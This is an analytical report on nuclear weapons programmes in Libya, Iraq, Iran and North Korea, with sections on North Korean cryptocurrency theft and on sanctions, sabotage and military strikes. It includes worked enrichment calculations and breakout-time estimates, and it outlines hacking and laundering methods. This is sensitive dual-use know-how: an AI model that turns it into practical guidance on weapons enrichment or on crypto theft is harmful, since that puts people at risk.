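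Albright, Stricker and Wood, in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (2013), counted roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years. Foreign supplies were important to almost all of them, and almost all had also benefited from another country's classified information.

Both findings can be true. A government that can buy a proven design will usually do so, so buying one doesn't show that it had no alternative. But the countries that managed alone include Italy and Sweden, whose engineers had much better factories and suppliers than North Korea's.

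Kemp and the two sociologists also disagree less than they seem to, because the sociologists wrote mainly about bombs and Kemp about the simplest useful centrifuge. Copying a demanding machine may take more tacit knowledge than designing a simple one. Pakistan copied its centrifuges, and its main plant was not fully working until 1984, six years after the country first enriched uranium. Breivik and Toft (2007), in *The A. Q. Khan network*, attribute the delay to problems that Pakistan could not solve by buying things, and to political pressure that led engineers to put speed before precision, after which the machines broke down.

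Kemp keeps one firm requirement, that a state must know how to run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states that did not.

### Four centrifuge programmes

Libya came closest to buying a bomb programme ready-made. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, list what it received besides its order for 10,000 P-2 machines:

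- 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and another 200 to follow
- most of the equipment for a workshop to make centrifuge parts
- drawings of 95 to 97 percent of a Chinese warhead first tested in 1966.

Libya got almost nothing out of the parts and designs it imported. It assembled one cascade of nine centrifuges and, by its own account, never put uranium into it. It also told inspectors that it had not checked whether the warhead drawings were any good.

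Libya's failure is only weak evidence that it lacked skill, though, because the package it received was incomplete. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, it had not received any rotors, the parts that spin, for its large P-2 order. Albright and Hinderstein thought that with a few more years of deliveries and advice, Libya could have made significant amounts of highly enriched uranium. That would have required Libyan engineers to do much better with 10,000 machines than they had with 20.

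Iraq had far more scientists than Libya and bought good equipment, including vacuum furnaces for casting uranium and high-speed cameras for studying implosions. It spent most of the 1980s on older ways of enriching uranium, with little success. In 1987 it turned to centrifuges, but Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that this work also floundered until several disaffected German engineers came to help. With them, Iraq built and tested a modified European centrifuge within about three and a half years, just before the Gulf War of January 1991. Iraq needed experienced people as well as equipment, much as the tacit-knowledge argument predicts.

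Iraq's bomb design was less advanced. Its engineers had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but had not settled on a final one. They probably wanted the weapon to fit on a Scud missile, which left little room for explosive, so they compensated with a core so close to a chain reaction that one inspector told colleagues he would not want to be nearby if the bomb fell off a desk.

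Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987, did small secret tests with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002, and began testing a complete cascade of 164 machines in April 2006. It had help throughout, including 13 official meetings with its suppliers between 1994 and 1999. The head of Iran's atomic agency reportedly said in 2006 that early centrifuges had broken because technicians assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces that were enough to unbalance the rotor. The work took 19 years partly because Iran lacked skill, but also because it was working in secret and suspended enrichment from late 2003 to January 2006 during negotiations.

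North Korea was probably faster. On 12 November 2010 it showed its new enrichment plant at Yongbyon to three visitors from Stanford University, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. He had expected a few small cascades. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) writes that he was "stunned by the size and sophistication" of the plant. He describes two clean halls with what the chief engineer said were 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, and a control room that would have fitted into a modern American plant.

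The engineer said the plant could do 8,000 SWU of enrichment work a year, that North Koreans had made every component, and that construction had begun only in April 2009. Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running, and he got no concrete answer when he asked how the workers had made the rotors and bearings. He suspected that North Korea had practised elsewhere first, and he cited evidence that its specialists had trained at Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. If they did train there, they learned in person what Iran had to learn from drawings, parts and occasional meetings.

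On the same visit, Hecker saw a project to build a small power reactor of a type that North Korea had never built and for which it had no foreign model to copy. Its young designers had never designed a reactor, though veterans of the older plutonium reactor were to advise them. The designers planned to start the reactor in 2012, but the IAEA saw no signs that it was operating until late 2023.

### Why most of the work comes before weapons grade

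The SWU makes it possible to compare plants and to see how far a stock of enriched uranium is from a bomb. It depends on a "value function", which the physicist Paul Dirac derived. For uranium in which a fraction *x* is uranium-235, the value of each kilogram is:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the uranium approaches either pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238, so it measures how thoroughly the two kinds have been sorted. A plant turns feed into an enriched product and depleted waste, known as tails. The work it does is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in:

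SWU = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)

The amounts are in kilograms. Enrichment destroys no uranium-235, so the amount of feed equals the amount of product multiplied by (product share − waste share) / (feed share − waste share). The table applies both formulas to 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

| | From natural uranium | From 60 percent uranium |
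|---|---|---|
| Feed | 5,456 kg at 0.711% | 43.75 kg at 60% |
| Waste | 5,431 kg at 0.3% | 18.75 kg at 20% |
| Total value of product | 44 | 44 |
| Total value of waste | 31,345 | 16 |
| Total value of feed | 26,566 | 4 |
| **Work needed** | **4,823 SWU** | **56 SWU** |

The IR-1, Iran's early machine and its version of the P-1, managed about 0.9 SWU a year, according to the AEI Critical Threats Project (2012). At that rate, enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 centrifuge-years (5,400 machines running for a year). Starting from 60 percent uranium takes about 62. In November 2011, Iran was feeding uranium into 6,208 machines at Natanz. In theory, these could have produced enough for a bomb in a little over ten months from natural uranium, or in under four days from 60 percent uranium. In practice, operators would also need time to rearrange the pipes or pass the gas through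 the same cascades repeatedly, and they would lose some material when turning the gas into metal.

The last step is short because little uranium-238 is left to remove. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. The table below shows how the rest of the pile would shrink if none of those seven were lost. The last column gives the share of the total work, assuming the plant always discards waste at 0.3 percent.

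| Uranium-235 | Atoms left | Work done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 3.5% | 200 | 58% |
| 20% | 35 | 89% |
| 60% | 12 | 97% |
| 90% | 8 | 100% |

More than half of the work is therefore finished when the uranium is ready for a power station. The final step, from 60 percent, takes only 56 SWU, even less than the table implies, because the plant can leave waste that is still 20 percent uranium-235. Making the 44 kilograms of 60 percent uranium takes about 5,500 SWU, so the final step adds roughly 1 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found the same share for Iran's whole stock of over 400 kilograms, which would take 564 SWU to enrich to 90 percent, compared with some 55,000 already used to produce it.

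Better centrifuges shorten every step of enrichment. A centrifuge's output rises steeply with its speed, which is limited by the rotor's strength relative to its weight, so both countries wanted special steel and carbon fibre. Iran's IR-2m and IR-4 produce an estimated 3 to 5 separative work units (SWU) a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. The capacity North Korea claimed for Yongbyon works out to 4 SWU a year per machine. At that rate, the hall Hecker saw could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in about seven months.

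### Learning from missiles that failed

Failures at enrichment plants are mostly hidden, whereas other countries can track a missile that breaks up in flight. North Korea's early missiles needed so few test flights that some engineers suspected it had imported them. Under Kim Jong Un, its test record looks much more like that of a country developing its own missiles.

| Rocket or missile | Record |
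|---|---|
| Satellite rockets | Three failures to reach orbit from 1998, then success in December 2012 |
| Musudan | One clear success in eight launches in 2016 |
| Hwasong-12 | Three failures in April 2017, then success in May |
| Hwasong-17 (ICBM) | Exploded soon after launch in March 2022, flew in November |
| Hwasong-18 (solid-fuelled ICBM) | Three flights in 2023, no known failure |

The Musudan is the clearest example of how unreliable an untested copy can be. North Korea built it to reach Guam by lengthening a Soviet submarine missile. It paraded the missile in 2010 and seems to have given it to the army without a test flight. The first launch, on 15 April 2016, failed, as did two on 28 April and one on 31 May. On 22 June, one missile broke up and a second, with fins added to steady it, climbed more than 1,400 kilometres. Two launches in October failed, though some analysts think those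 were of a different missile.

North Korea then dropped the Musudan. One lesson it took from the failures was to stop trying to fix the missile. In March 2017 it ground-tested the new engine that powered that year's Hwasong-12 and ICBM flights. Outsiders cannot be sure why each Musudan launch failed, and American sabotage may have contributed. But the failures did not delay the larger programme for long, because the engineers were already developing a second engine.

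North Korea moved to solid fuel more slowly, in steps. To make a solid-fuelled motor, workers mix the fuel with an oxidiser, pour the mixture into a casing and let it set. A crack or bubble gives the flame more surface to burn, which raises the pressure and can burst the casing. Los Alamos had much the same problem with its explosives, and it gets harder as motors get bigger. North Korea started in the mid-2000s with a copy of a small Soviet battlefield missile. After several failures, it flew a solid-fuelled submarine missile about 500 kilometres in August 2016, then a land-based version in February 2017. The Hwasong-18 followed in April 2023, about 18 years after the first small missile.

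### Whether personal rule ruins weapons programmes

The American political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks the main obstacle to building a bomb is bad management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and an article the same year, he pointed out that all seven countries that began a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Technology had meanwhile become easier to get, so he looked for the cause in the governments.

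Many of the later projects took place under rulers who treated the state as their own property. Hymans argues that such rulers promote loyalists, set impossible deadlines and punish honest reports of failure, which destroys the professional independence scientists need to do difficult work. His clearest example is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of the country's best nuclear physicists, and later put him in charge of much of the bomb programme.

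Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed scientists from both countries, reached a different view of Iraq in *Unclear Physics* (2016). She found that for much of the 1980s Saddam's scientists had too little supervision rather than too much. They lacked direction, competed with one another and exaggerated their progress. The work sped up late in the decade, when the regime imposed tighter control and deadlines, and by 1991 Iraq was fairly close to a breakthrough.

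Libya never came close to building a nuclear weapon. Muammar Gaddafi had deliberately weakened the ordinary institutions of the state, so hardly anyone could plan a large project, keep skilled staff or check what suppliers had delivered. Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi both ruled personally, and Braut-Hegghammer explains the gap between their programmes mainly by how capable their states were. This explanation fits the centrifuge evidence better than Hymans's does, because Iraq could make use of its German engineers, while Libya could barely use the machines it had.

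North Korea is the hardest case for Hymans to explain. Few rulers have had more personal power than the Kims, yet their engineers built hydrogen bombs, or something close to them, and missiles able to reach the United States. When his book came out, North Korea had carried out only two nuclear tests, both small, and it was still reasonable to think its programme was botched. The four later tests and the ICBMs show that personal rule doesn't always prevent success.

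A weaker version of his claim still holds. North Korea took 27 years to go from reactor to first test, even longer than his average for late starters, although the eight-year freeze accounts for some of that time.

Hymans could also reply that the damage comes from meddling rather than personal rule itself, and that the Kims meddled less than Saddam did. Some evidence supports this. Kim Il Sung left the daily running of nuclear sites to others. Kim Jong Un publicly admitted within hours that a satellite launch had failed in April 2012, and after the engine test of March 2017 state media showed him carrying a delighted official on his back. But the regime chose which announcements and photographs to release. Unless researchers can measure meddling without knowing how a programme turned out, they can too easily notice it only in the ones that failed.

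## Theft by computer as a source of money and secrets

North Korea's state hackers steal the foreign currency that its buyers need to pay suppliers and smugglers, and the designs and test data that its engineers need but cannot produce at home. Once launderers have disguised its origin, the money can buy almost anything, but the designs help only engineers who know how to build from them.

Most of North Korea's expert hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence service, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). In 2016 the bureau's hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Around that time the bureau formed a team to steal cryptocurrency. One group that grew out of that team, which American investigators call TraderTraitor, later carried out the two largest cryptocurrency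 thefts in history.

### Cryptocurrency thefts by year

Cryptocurrency is digital money that works without a bank. A network of computers keeps a public record, called a blockchain, of which account holds which coins. Whoever has an account's secret key can move its coins, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer.

| Year | Amount stolen | Largest theft |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.4 billion | Liquid, $0.1 billion |
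| 2022 | $1.7 billion | Ronin, $0.6 billion |
| 2023 | $0.7 billion | Atomic Wallet, $0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $1.3 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | $2.0 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.4 billion |

The 2026 total comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, and the earlier totals come from yearly counts by Chainalysis. Both companies sell tracing services and so benefit from alarm about theft, but governments have reached similar figures. The monitoring team counted $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, a total of $2.84 billion, including only thefts it could firmly attribute to North Korea. The US State Department later added $400 million, taking the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions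 monitoring report* (2026).

The totals vary widely because a few very large thefts make up most of them. TRM Labs attributes 100 thefts to North Korea since 2017, and five of them account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion stolen. In the first half of 2026 the company counted only $643 million, according to RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*, a Thai news report. Roughly nine-tenths of the year's total came in October.

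Smaller thefts often start with a fake video call. The hackers use a stolen account to invite someone, play recordings of earlier victims (or sometimes AI-made deepfakes) as the other participants, and respond to a sound problem with a "fix" that installs malware. This scheme brought in more than $400 million over 18 months (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*).

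### How the hackers robbed Bybit and Binance

Hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, on 21 February 2025. They took over the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the software Bybit used to approve large transfers, and altered the approval page. Bybit's managers thought they were moving coins between the exchange's own accounts, but their approval gave the hackers control of an account that held much of Bybit's ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency.

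On 29 October 2026 hackers took more than four times as much from Binance, the world's largest exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. They submitted validly signed authorisations that let their code run in one of Binance's accounts, according to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). Binance first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop, then said it had found other points of entry. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor two days after the theft, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). Chainalysis had already done so, based on how the coins moved in the first hours.

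### Turning stolen coins into usable money

Anyone can watch stolen coins move on the public record, so launderers have to hide the trail before cashing out. They swap the coins for other kinds, spread them over thousands of accounts, move them from one blockchain to another and run them through mixers, services that pool many people's coins. Traders, mostly in China, then exchange the coins for ordinary money. The monitoring team found that North Korea had laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks.

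Much of the work of moving the stolen money is automatic. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the tracing company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 accounts in the first few days after the theft.

How much the thieves lose depends largely on which coins they take. Stablecoins, which are designed to stay worth a dollar each, have an issuer that can freeze them, while bitcoin and ether do not. The Binance hackers held billions of dollars in stablecoins and rushed to get rid of them. In nearly 20 minutes they swapped $325 million of stablecoins for ether worth $285 million, a loss of 12 percent. The first freezes came less than an hour after the theft began.

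By 23 November, American officials had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion of the Binance money, or about 45 percent, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Bybit did much worse because the hackers had taken mostly ether. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said companies had frozen only about 4 percent of the money and investigators had lost track of another 28 percent.

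A freeze does not return the money to its owner, and courts may take years to decide who gets it. Binance's first major recovery, in early December, was $28 million, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026).

About $3.5 billion of the Binance money, equal to a tenth of North Korea's estimated national income, was still out of reach in late November. The government will probably receive much less. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers bear the risk of freezes and presumably charge heavily for it, but nobody has published a reliable figure for their cut. The yearly totals therefore measure victims' losses, which are always larger than North Korea's gains.

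North Korea does not always need to turn cryptocurrency into cash. The monitoring team found that the country's officials had used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and copper, a metal used in munitions. When a supplier accepts stablecoins, the officials avoid the bank checks that make smuggling difficult.

### Remote jobs under false names

Thousands of North Koreans probably earn money abroad as programmers and other technology workers. They apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, so the employer believes it has hired an American or a European. A helper in the employer's country often receives the company laptop and keeps it online so the worker appears to be there. Christina Chapman kept such laptops at her home in Arizona, an arrangement known as a "laptop farm". American prosecutors said her operation helped North Koreans get jobs at more than 300 American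 companies and brought in over $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

The IT worker scheme earned between $350 million and $800 million a year as of 2024, according to CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*. People often quote only the higher figure, which looks high. The monitoring team estimated that a worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month and that 1,000 to 1,500 workers, the great majority of those it knew of, were in China. At those rates, the workers in China would earn between $42 million and $180 million a year. Reaching $800 million would take about 6,700 people earning $10,000 a month. The higher figure is possible because other workers operate from inside North Korea and one person can hold several jobs, but the published numbers do not add up to it.

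Several governments issued a joint advisory about the scheme in July 2026. The monitoring team had already advised employers to verify applicants' identities, avoid paying in cryptocurrency and question any request to pay an account in someone else's name.

Some of these workers also steal from their employers, but 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) warns against treating them as just another hacking unit. In 2024, thieves who were probably remote workers took $62.5 million in ether from an online game called Munchables. They had the skills to write the game's software but struggled to launder the money. Most remote workers may be more useful to the state for their steady income than for theft.

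### Whether hacking pays for the weapons

American officials have said for years that hacking pays for a large part of North Korea's weapons programme, and the FBI repeated the claim after the Binance theft. The most quoted estimates are these:

| Who made the estimate | Share that came from hacking |
|---|---|
| Anne Neuberger, a White House cyber official, July 2022 | Up to a third of the money for missiles |
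| Neuberger, May 2023 | About half of the money for missiles |
| One unnamed government, in a UN panel report of March 2024 | 40 percent of the money for weapons of mass destruction |

Neither Neuberger nor the unnamed government published a calculation. They may have had good intelligence, but outsiders cannot check what they counted as hacking or what they thought the weapons cost.

The $2 billion stolen in 2025 is about three times ICAN's estimate of North Korea's nuclear spending that year, but this comparison is not useful because the estimate is weak and does not cover every missile. It also mixes two kinds of cost, since the government pays its engineers and tunnel diggers in its own currency and needs dollars or yuan mainly for imports.

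Hacking's share of North Korea's foreign currency earnings is therefore more informative. The $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 was roughly a third of that year's total, according to IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024*, which implies total earnings of about $3.6 billion. If launderers kept a large part of the stolen money, the true share was lower.

Even perfect accounts would not show which dollars bought the missiles. Suppose the government earns $1 billion from hacking and $1 billion from coal, then spends half of the total on missile parts and half on fuel and consumer goods. The effect of the hacking depends on what the government would have cut without it, not on which billion officials label as missile money. The government kept developing rockets during a famine, so it would probably have cut apartments, fuel and luxuries before missiles. Stopping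 the thefts might then hurt the economy a good deal while having little effect on the weapons programme.

The best evidence linking this income directly to weapons programs is who employs the hackers and remote workers. The monitoring team found that nearly all of them answer to bodies under UN sanctions for weapons work, including the department that runs the munitions industry and the ministry in charge of atomic energy. Weapons builders who control their own foreign income do not have to wait for the state to distribute it. But 38 North points out that remote workers' earnings also pay for domestic construction and consumer goods.

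Hacking did not pay for North Korea's first bomb, which the country tested in October 2006, more than two years before bitcoin existed. Its hackers had only just started stealing cryptocurrency when it carried out its sixth nuclear test and first ICBM flights in 2017. The stolen money could have helped expand the arsenal since then, and the estimated number of warheads doubled between 2023 and 2026. But North Korea was also selling shells and missiles to Russia in those years, so the timing does not show which source of income mattered more.

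### Breaking into weapons makers

To steal secrets, North Korean hackers target defence, aerospace and engineering companies around the world. Stealing money can help fund this work. In 2021 and 2022, Rim Jong Hyok and other North Korean hackers locked the computers of five American hospitals and medical providers and demanded ransoms. American prosecutors say the group spent some of the proceeds on servers for breaking into defence companies and government agencies. The group took more than 30 gigabytes of data from one American contractor, but the technical information was unclassified and much of it dated from 2010 or earlier.

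The best-known intrusion into a missile maker was in Russia, which is friendly to North Korea. Reuters reported in August 2023 that North Korean hackers had spent at least five months inside the network of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a missile design firm near Moscow, before the company noticed them in May 2022. They could read its emails and move between parts of its network. The American security company SentinelOne learned of the breach because someone at the firm accidentally leaked internal emails while investigating it.

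Reuters could not establish whether the hackers took any files. The firm develops hypersonic missiles and has experience sealing liquid fuel into missiles at the factory, so crews do not have to fuel them before launch. North Korea wanted both technologies, but it had already announced a test of a hypersonic missile with factory-sealed fuel in September 2021, and the known breach seems to have begun late that year. Markus Schiller, one of the German rocket engineers who suspect that North Korea received Soviet hardware, told Reuters that plans alone would not help much in building such missiles.

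He is probably right about copying a complete missile, for the same reasons that centrifuge drawings were not enough for Libya. Stolen files could still help engineers who already have a working design, for example by showing them which approaches failed in Russian tests. Investigators might never learn of such help, because a stolen calculation, unlike an American chip, can't be found in missile wreckage. Although there is good evidence that North Korea tries to steal weapons secrets, there is very little public evidence that any stolen file changed a weapon.

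### What Iran steals and how it uses cryptocurrency

The clearest Iranian case involves software, which a thief can use without learning to manufacture anything. In 2012 hackers broke into Arrow Tech, a small company in Vermont, and stole a program for designing projectiles, from bullets to guided artillery shells. American law restricted the program's export, but prosecutors said an Iranian businessman then marketed it to Iranian universities and military bodies. The charges do not show that the program improved any missile.

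Other Iranian hackers have collected a wider range of technical information. In 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of academic data and other material from universities and companies worldwide, partly for the Revolutionary Guards. In 2020 they charged three more over a campaign to steal American aerospace and satellite technology, but none of the twelve has stood trial.

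Iran needs to steal cryptocurrency much less than North Korea does, because it can sell oil. It uses cryptocurrency mainly to make payments that banks would block. It has also allowed companies to "mine" bitcoin, or earn new coins by running computers that maintain the public record of transactions. Mining takes a lot of electricity, which is cheap in Iran, so it lets the country turn energy into money it can spend abroad. Elliptic estimated in 2021 that about 4.5 percent of the world's bitcoin mining took place in Iran.

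Chainalysis linked more than $3 billion of cryptocurrency received in 2025 to the Revolutionary Guards and their networks. The figure includes money that only passed through their accounts, so it does not show how much they earned. Iran's cryptocurrency can also be stolen. In June 2025 a pro-Israel group took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, and sent it to accounts that nobody can open.

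## How far sanctions, sabotage and war held the programmes back

Other governments have tried to stop both programmes with sanctions, bargains, sabotage and bombs. Analysts call all such efforts denial, and it can have three results that people often confuse:

- **Prevention:** the state never gets the weapon, though it would have done otherwise.
- **Delay:** the state gets the weapon, but later.
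- **Higher cost:** the state gets the weapon at about the same time but pays more for it, in money, lost trade or poorer quality.

Any figure for how long sanctions, sabotage or war delayed a programme is an estimate, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For Iran, published estimates usually cover how long it would need to build a bomb if it decided to. An attack that adds six months to that time delays a bomb by six months only if Iran was building one.

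### Sanctions on the two states

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test. They covered arms, weapons-related goods and luxuries. The council did not seriously restrict ordinary trade until 2016, after the fourth test. By the end of 2017 it had banned the country's exports of coal, iron ore, textiles and seafood, capped its oil imports, and told other countries to send North Korean workers home within two years.

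The later sanctions badly hurt North Korea's economy. KOTRA, the South Korean trade agency, estimated North Korea's 2018 exports at about $240 million, 86 percent less than the year before, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the economy shrank by about 4 percent. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close the Yongbyon site if Trump lifted the main sanctions of the previous three years. Trump wanted more, and they left without a deal. Kim evidently wanted the sanctions lifted, but not enough to give up the whole programme. In 2022 North Korea fired more ballistic missiles than in any earlier year.

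The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, when Iran had barely started enriching uranium, and tightened them until 2010. American and European sanctions did more damage. The United States threatened to cut foreign banks and oil buyers off from its financial system if they dealt with Iran, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. Iran's economy shrank by about 7 percent that year.

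The sanctions did not stop enrichment from growing, since Iran nearly doubled its centrifuges in the same period, but they did give Iran a reason to bargain. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to get the sanctions lifted. But American negotiators had also signalled in secret talks in Oman that Iran could keep some enrichment, a concession it had demanded for years, so sanctions alone do not explain the deal that followed.

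### The bargains of 1994 and 2015

| | Agreed Framework, 1994 | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and North Korea | Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China |
| Reactors | One shut down; work on two larger ones stopped | Core of the unfinished Arak reactor removed and filled with concrete |
| Enrichment | Only an indirect promise not to enrich | 5,060 centrifuges enriching, out of about 19,000 installed before; limit of 3.67 percent |
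| Existing material | 8,000 spent fuel rods kept under inspection | Stock capped at 300 kg of uranium gas; about 11 tonnes of material shipped to Russia |
| In return | 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors | Relief from UN, European and many American sanctions |
| Breakdown | 2002–03 | American exit in 2018; Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |

The Agreed Framework, which halted construction of two North Korean reactors, is the clearest case of prevention in either country. American officials estimated that the reactors could have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 30 bombs at 8 kilograms each and several times North Korea's entire stock today. By the time the deal collapsed, the structures had decayed so badly that North Korea never finished them.

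The deal did not stop North Korea from acquiring centrifuges, and it collapsed over them. Washington and its partners stopped sending fuel oil in 2002, and North Korea then separated the plutonium in the 8,000 rods. Critics conclude that the deal only rewarded cheating. Its defenders reply that the United States abandoned a working limit on plutonium over an enrichment effort that was still years from producing much enriched uranium. The defenders have the stronger case because the material in the rods was the immediate danger, but nobody knows how long North Korea would have kept to the freeze.

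Negotiators designed the 2015 deal so that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials had estimated two to three months. The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of its early centrifuges, which together do about 4,550 separative work units (SWU) a year at 0.9 SWU each. Producing enough for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 4,820 SWU, or roughly 13 months. Starting with the permitted stock of enriched uranium would save some 940 SWU and cut the time to about ten months.

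Iran kept to the enrichment limits for a year after Trump left the deal. It then went past them step by step. In June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran was making, a gap that the IAEA (2025) considers impossible to repair. By early 2023 a senior American defence official thought Iran could enrich enough for one bomb in about 12 days. When Western governments censured it in November 2024, Iran announced a quadrupling of its monthly output of 60 percent uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

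Even supporters of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal accepted that it was only a temporary solution. The cap on centrifuges would have begun to lapse after ten years, and the deal did not limit missiles.

### The return of UN sanctions in September 2025

The 2015 deal contained an unusual clause known as snapback. If a party complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. The restored resolutions require Iran to stop all enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work.

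Russia and China call the snapback of UN sanctions invalid and do not apply them. The economic effect of snapback is hard to separate from that of the much harsher American sanctions already in place, but its effect on inspections is clearer. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked the agency to report on Iran's compliance with the resolutions Iran Watch (2025) describes as "restored by snapback", and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

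### Stuxnet, explosions and killings

The United States and Israel almost certainly built the computer worm Stuxnet, though neither has admitted it. The worm took over the equipment that controlled motor speeds at Natanz, ran the centrifuges too fast and then too slowly, and hid the changes from the operators. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies IAEA reports, thinks Stuxnet probably broke them.

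Officials in the Obama administration told *The New York Times* that the Stuxnet worm and related sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, challenged this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), noting that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising and arguing that the attack had probably led Iran to protect its plants better. Output might have risen faster without the worm, so both could be partly right. But Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges within about a year, and this model, the IR-1, broke down often even without sabotage, so two years looks too high.

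Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists in Tehran. In November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons project that Iran halted in 2003. Iran blames Israel for all five killings, and most outside experts agree. Israel openly killed more scientists in June 2025, at least 14 by one Israeli official's count. They included Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a bomb in 2010 and later run Iran's atomic agency.

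The effect of these deaths depends on how much the scientists knew that nobody had written down. Thousands of Iranians have worked with centrifuges, so killing a few could hardly stop enrichment, but far fewer have practical experience of weapon design. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the institute, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended, though nobody can test that unless Iran tries to build one.

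Sabotage may also have sped up Iran's programme. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, parliament ordered the government to enrich to 20 percent and reduce inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 percent for the first time, which brought it closer to a bomb. Iran might have taken these steps anyway to put pressure on the new American president, Joe Biden.

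### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning. Israel's bombing lasted until 24 June. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 bombs weighing more than 13 tonnes each on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. A think tank concluded from IAEA reports that nearly 22,000 centrifuges had stopped (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

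Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Estimates of the damage from within the American government were lower and varied widely. The figures below, apart from the Pentagon's, come from MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025); *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald; and Jacobson's *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's 'essential denuclearization'* (2026).

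| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | Setback to the programme | A few months |
| Pentagon spokesman, July 2025 | Setback to the programme | One to two years |
| US intelligence agencies, before the strikes | Time to enrich enough uranium and build a bomb | Three to six months |
| The same agencies, after the strikes | Time to enrich enough uranium and build a bomb | Nine months to a year |
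| Richard Nephew of Columbia University, August 2026 | Time to build a bomb from scratch | A couple of years |

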